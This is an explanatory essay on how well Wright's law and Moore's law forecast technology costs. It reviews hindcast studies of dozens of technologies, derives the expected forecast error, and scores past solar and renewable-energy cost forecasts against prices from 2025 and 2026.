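Forecasts with either Wright's law or Moore's law assume that whatever has lowered a product's cost, including the supply of new designs, will keep doing so. A good fit to past data doesn't test this assumption, because the forecaster fits the line to those same data. A hindcast is a fairer test. Suppose we have a product's costs from 1970 to 1989. We fit the law to only the first six years, forecast the cost in each of the next 14, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. Then we fit the law to the years 1971 to 1976 and repeat, and so on to the end of the record. This gives 105 forecasts, but they overlap so much that they provide far fewer independent tests.

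### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken yearly figures for both production and cost or price. They tested six formulas, which differ in what the cost depends on:

- cumulative production (Wright's law)
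- cumulative production one year earlier
- time (Moore's law)
- the current year's production, a formula for economies of scale proposed by Goddard
- cumulative production and the current year's production, following Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen
- cumulative production and time, following Nordhaus

Each forecast's error was the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. By this measure, if a product costs $1, forecasts of $2 and 50 cents are equally bad.

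Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster as forecasts reached further ahead, but the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did clearly worse over short periods, though not by much, which suggests that experience matters as well as scale. Few of the 62 products ever had a large fall in yearly output, which would have made it easier to distinguish Goddard's formula from Wright's law.

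Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is another sign that the effects of experience and time are hard to separate.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Hindcasts using Wright's law also rely on information that a real forecaster would not have. Moore's law forecasts the cost at a given date, but Wright's law forecasts it at a given cumulative production, so the hindcasts need production figures from the years being forecast. If an unexpected fall in price attracted extra buyers, those figures already contain some information about the price. A narrow win over Moore's law under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that experience lowers costs.

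### Sahal's identity

Sahal's point that two exponential trends together produce a power law explains the near-tie. Suppose a product's cost falls at a steady rate p per year, for any reason at all:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−pt)

Suppose also that production has grown at a steady rate g for a long time. Cumulative production n then grows at the same rate:

n(t) = n(0) × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = log(n/n(0)) / g. Putting this into the first gives

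c = c(0) × (n/n(0))^(−p/g)

If a technology's log price falls by a constant p each year and its log cumulative production rises by a constant g, its price follows Wright's law with a learning exponent of p/g, although the derivation doesn't assume any learning. Nagy and colleagues measured p, g and the exponent separately for each technology and found that the exponent was nearly always close to p/g. Lafond and colleagues found the same in their forecasting study of 51 technologies. For solar modules, they measured a p of 0.121 and a g of 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches the exponent they estimated directly.

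The identity also explains some strange learning rates. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the costs of isopropyl alcohol and Danish wind turbines both fell by just under 4 per cent a year. Cumulative production grew by about 2 per cent a year for the chemical and by more than 40 per cent for the turbines, so the estimated learning rates are 69 per cent for isopropyl alcohol and 5 per cent for wind turbines. The figure for the chemical comes from nine years in which cumulative production rose by only about a fifth. Perhaps chemical makers do learn that much more from each doubling, but we would see the same contrast if costs fell with time regardless of production.

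Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at its old rate, but their forecasts differ when growth changes. Suppose that cost has been falling at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year and production has been growing at 30 per cent, so that the learning exponent is one-third. If yearly output then stops growing, cumulative production equals about three and a third years of output at that point and thirteen and a third ten years later, or four times as much. Over those ten years, Wright's law gives a fall in cost to 4^(−1/3), or 63 per cent of the starting level, while Moore's law gives a fall to e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

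### How large an error to expect

When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, their forecast for 2010 was well below the 2009 cost, because expensive materials had pushed the cost above its trend and they assumed it would return immediately. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead start every forecast from the latest cost. In their version of Moore's law, the yearly change in log cost is a constant average plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock persists.

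This gives a formula for the size of the error. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has used, and τ the number of years ahead. Over those years the cost receives τ new shocks, whose variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster also has only an estimate of the average yearly change, with a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so after τ years it has grown τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m. The expected squared error in log cost is the sum of the two:

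K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five yearly changes in the data, a ten-year forecast and a K of 0.1, the variance of the forecast error in log cost is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.30. Its square root is about 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.73. If the forecast is $1, the cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 58 cents and $1.73. With 30 yearly changes, the factor drops to 1.44. Even a forecaster who knew the true average change would face a factor of 1.37, because future shocks are unpredictable.

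Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon τ about as the formula predicted, but they were roughly twice as large. Shocks partly carry over from one year to the next, so a bad year is often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the calculated errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. The correction raises the factor in the example from 1.7 to about 2.

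They chose the strength of this carry-over to fit the errors, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives a much weaker carry-over. Still, a single adjustable number could easily have failed to match the errors over 20 horizons. Beyond about 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

### Wright's law in yearly changes

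Lafond and colleagues treated Wright's law in the same way:

change in log cost = −b × change in log cumulative production + shock

If σ is the standard deviation of these shocks, the expected squared error, before any allowance for carry-over, is

σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × f² / (r² + s²)]

Here r is the average yearly growth of log cumulative production in the past, s is the standard deviation of that growth, and f is its average over the forecast period. If growth has been constant and continues at the same rate, s is zero, f equals r, and the formula reduces to the one for Moore's law. More erratic growth makes s larger and the error smaller, because the forecaster has seen how cost changes at different rates of growth.

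Cumulative production is rarely that erratic, because adding up output smooths its fluctuations. Solar production was more erratic than most, but its variation reduces the second term by only about 15 per cent.

Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law in the hindcasts, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual production figures. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For solar modules, the typical unexplained yearly change in log price was 0.145 with Wright's law and 0.153 with Moore's. An earlier test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but the larger studies do not support this.

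One step in the calculation may have made the two laws' forecasts more alike. Most of the records start after production began, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much had been produced earlier. They divided output in the first recorded year by the average annual growth rate of output. If a product's output was 100 units in that year, the estimate is 1,000 earlier units with growth of 10 per cent a year and 10,000 with growth of 1 per cent. This method assumes that production had always grown exponentially, which smooths cumulative production and makes it look more like a time trend.

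The choice of technologies has a larger effect on what we can learn from the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 with no statistically significant fall in cost over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. Lafond and colleagues used the rest, except for two products with unsuitable production data. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which products to leave out. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The hindcasts therefore measure how well the laws forecast products whose costs turned out to fall, and are much less useful for judging whether a new product's costs will fall.

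### Scoring the solar forecasts

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. They expected the price to fall by about 10 per cent a year after inflation, which gives a central forecast for 2025 of 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. They used 33 yearly changes and a K of 0.15, which with their carry-over gives a typical error factor of about 2.3.

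In November 2025 Chinese exporters were charging 8.8 cents a watt for TOPCon modules, a common type of silicon panel, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). By late July 2026 the price had risen to 10.9 cents, according to the magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). US inflation has totaled somewhat more than a third since 2013, so those prices are about 6.5 and 8 cents in 2013 dollars.

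| Cents per watt, 2013 dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 25 | 22 |
| Range with two chances in three | 11–56 | 9–53 |
| Range with 95 per cent probability | 5–127 | 4–125 |
| Chinese export price | 6.5 | 8 |

Both prices fall within the 95 per cent range but near its lower end. Under the forecast, the chance of a price as low as 2025's was about one in twenty, and the chance of one as low as 2026's was about one in nine.

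The result depends on which market's price we use. The Chinese figure leaves out shipping and import duties. PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November* gives an American price of about 20 cents in 2013 dollars, which is more than three times the Chinese price and close to the central forecast. The standard long-run series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), combines three sources and switches in 2010 to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe.

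A global average avoids some of this difficulty. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that the average module price has fallen by 75 per cent since 2017. Lafond and colleagues' central forecast was that log prices would fall by 0.121 a year, which would have taken until 2028 or 2029 to produce the same fall. Both forecasts were too cautious, although Lafond and colleagues also assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37 per cent a year, and a complete test would have to use the actual growth.

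Recent prices may also exaggerate how far manufacturing costs have fallen. China has been trying to curb overcapacity among its solar manufacturers, and makers with idle factories may sell below full cost. The price then rose for reasons unrelated to manufacturers' experience. It jumped to 11.5 cents in January 2026, when buyers were reacting to the removal of Chinese export rebates and to more expensive cells, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026).

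On the whole, this is a respectable forecast for 12 years ahead, because the direction was right and the error was smaller than the stated margin. But the upper end of the 95 per cent range for 2025 is 26 times the lower end, so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

The 2013 forecast for solar electricity erred the other way and was too low. Nagy and colleagues expected power from household systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They noted that power from large solar farms usually costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 2.3 cents in 2025. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) put the global average for new solar farms at 4.4 cents, or roughly 3 cents at 2009 prices. The difference is well within the expected error, a factor of 2 for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030.

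### Energy forecasts since 2022

Way and colleagues applied the yearly-change version of Wright's law to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. When they forecast past costs from earlier data and each technology's actual growth, most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. The forecasts did worse for electrolysers because their record was short and volatile.

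Earlier projections from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate and inform international climate reports, underestimated how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall. Across 2,905 projections, the average fall between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the average projected rate.

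Many such models use Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast a technology can spread and set minimums for its cost. Solar costs repeatedly fell below those minimums, so the failed projections are evidence against the added limits more than against the law. Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for minimum costs and did not use them.

It is still early to judge their own forecasts. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95 per cent ranges. Farmer helped develop the method. The ranges are also wide. With rapid growth, the range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

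Dardour and colleagues found that the installed cost of large batteries fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, while the cost of solar electricity stayed at its 2024 level of $44 per megawatt-hour. Solar equipment became cheaper, but financing became more expensive and new solar farms produced slightly less from the same capacity. The researchers expect solar and onshore wind costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before. One flat year is poor evidence of a lasting slowdown, because even module prices alone vary so much around their trend that we should expect no fall in about one year in five.

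Wind power may need a different forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. They suggest this is because larger turbines are harder to install. If both trends continue, the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, because the costs that are not falling will come to dominate the total, as raw material did for the invented airplane. This floor comes from data on the components, unlike the floors that modellers had assumed.

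Even so, the exact figure looks doubtful. Dardour and colleagues already put the global average for new onshore wind at $33 in 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study averages costs across countries, since China built three-quarters of the new wind capacity that year and its costs averaged $27.

Solar power may eventually show whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts costs better. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. With plausible slower growth, Wright's law predicts $12 to $15. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, so a cost of $11 in 2050 would hardly show which law is more accurate.

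### Predicting a trend and changing it

Wright's law will give useful forecasts even if production has no effect on cost, as long as the two keep moving together as they have. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will need cheap batteries in ten years, for example, needs to know what batteries will probably cost, but not why. Moore's law is simpler for this purpose because the company doesn't also have to forecast production. With the solar exponent of 0.38, a forecaster who expects log cumulative production to grow by 0.32 a year for ten years will be wrong about the price by a factor of nearly 1.6 if it actually grows by 0.20 a year, even if Wright's law holds exactly.

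A government deciding whether to buy more batteries than the market would needs to know how much the extra production will lower their cost. For the product whose cost falls by 0.10 a year in logarithms while cumulative production grows by 0.30, an order that doubles cumulative production at once will cut the cost by 21 per cent if experience is the whole cause. If cost depends only on time, the order will have no effect on it. A hindcast can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would score the same. The wartime evidence suggests that cost often depends on both experience and time.

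Way and colleagues forecast for both purposes. They compared a rapid replacement of fossil fuels with a future in which the energy system hardly changes, and found about an 80 per cent chance that the rapid change would be cheaper, even without counting damage from climate change. In their main calculation, building more solar farms and batteries makes these technologies cheaper. They chose Wright's law partly because it fits the intuition that more effort should bring more progress. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but it doesn't test whether more production causes costs to fall.

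They then repeated the calculation with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions, because replacing expensive fuel with cheap electricity saves money whatever made the electricity cheap. The case for a rapid change therefore does not depend entirely on Wright's law being causal, but the claim that buying more solar panels and batteries will itself make them cheaper does.
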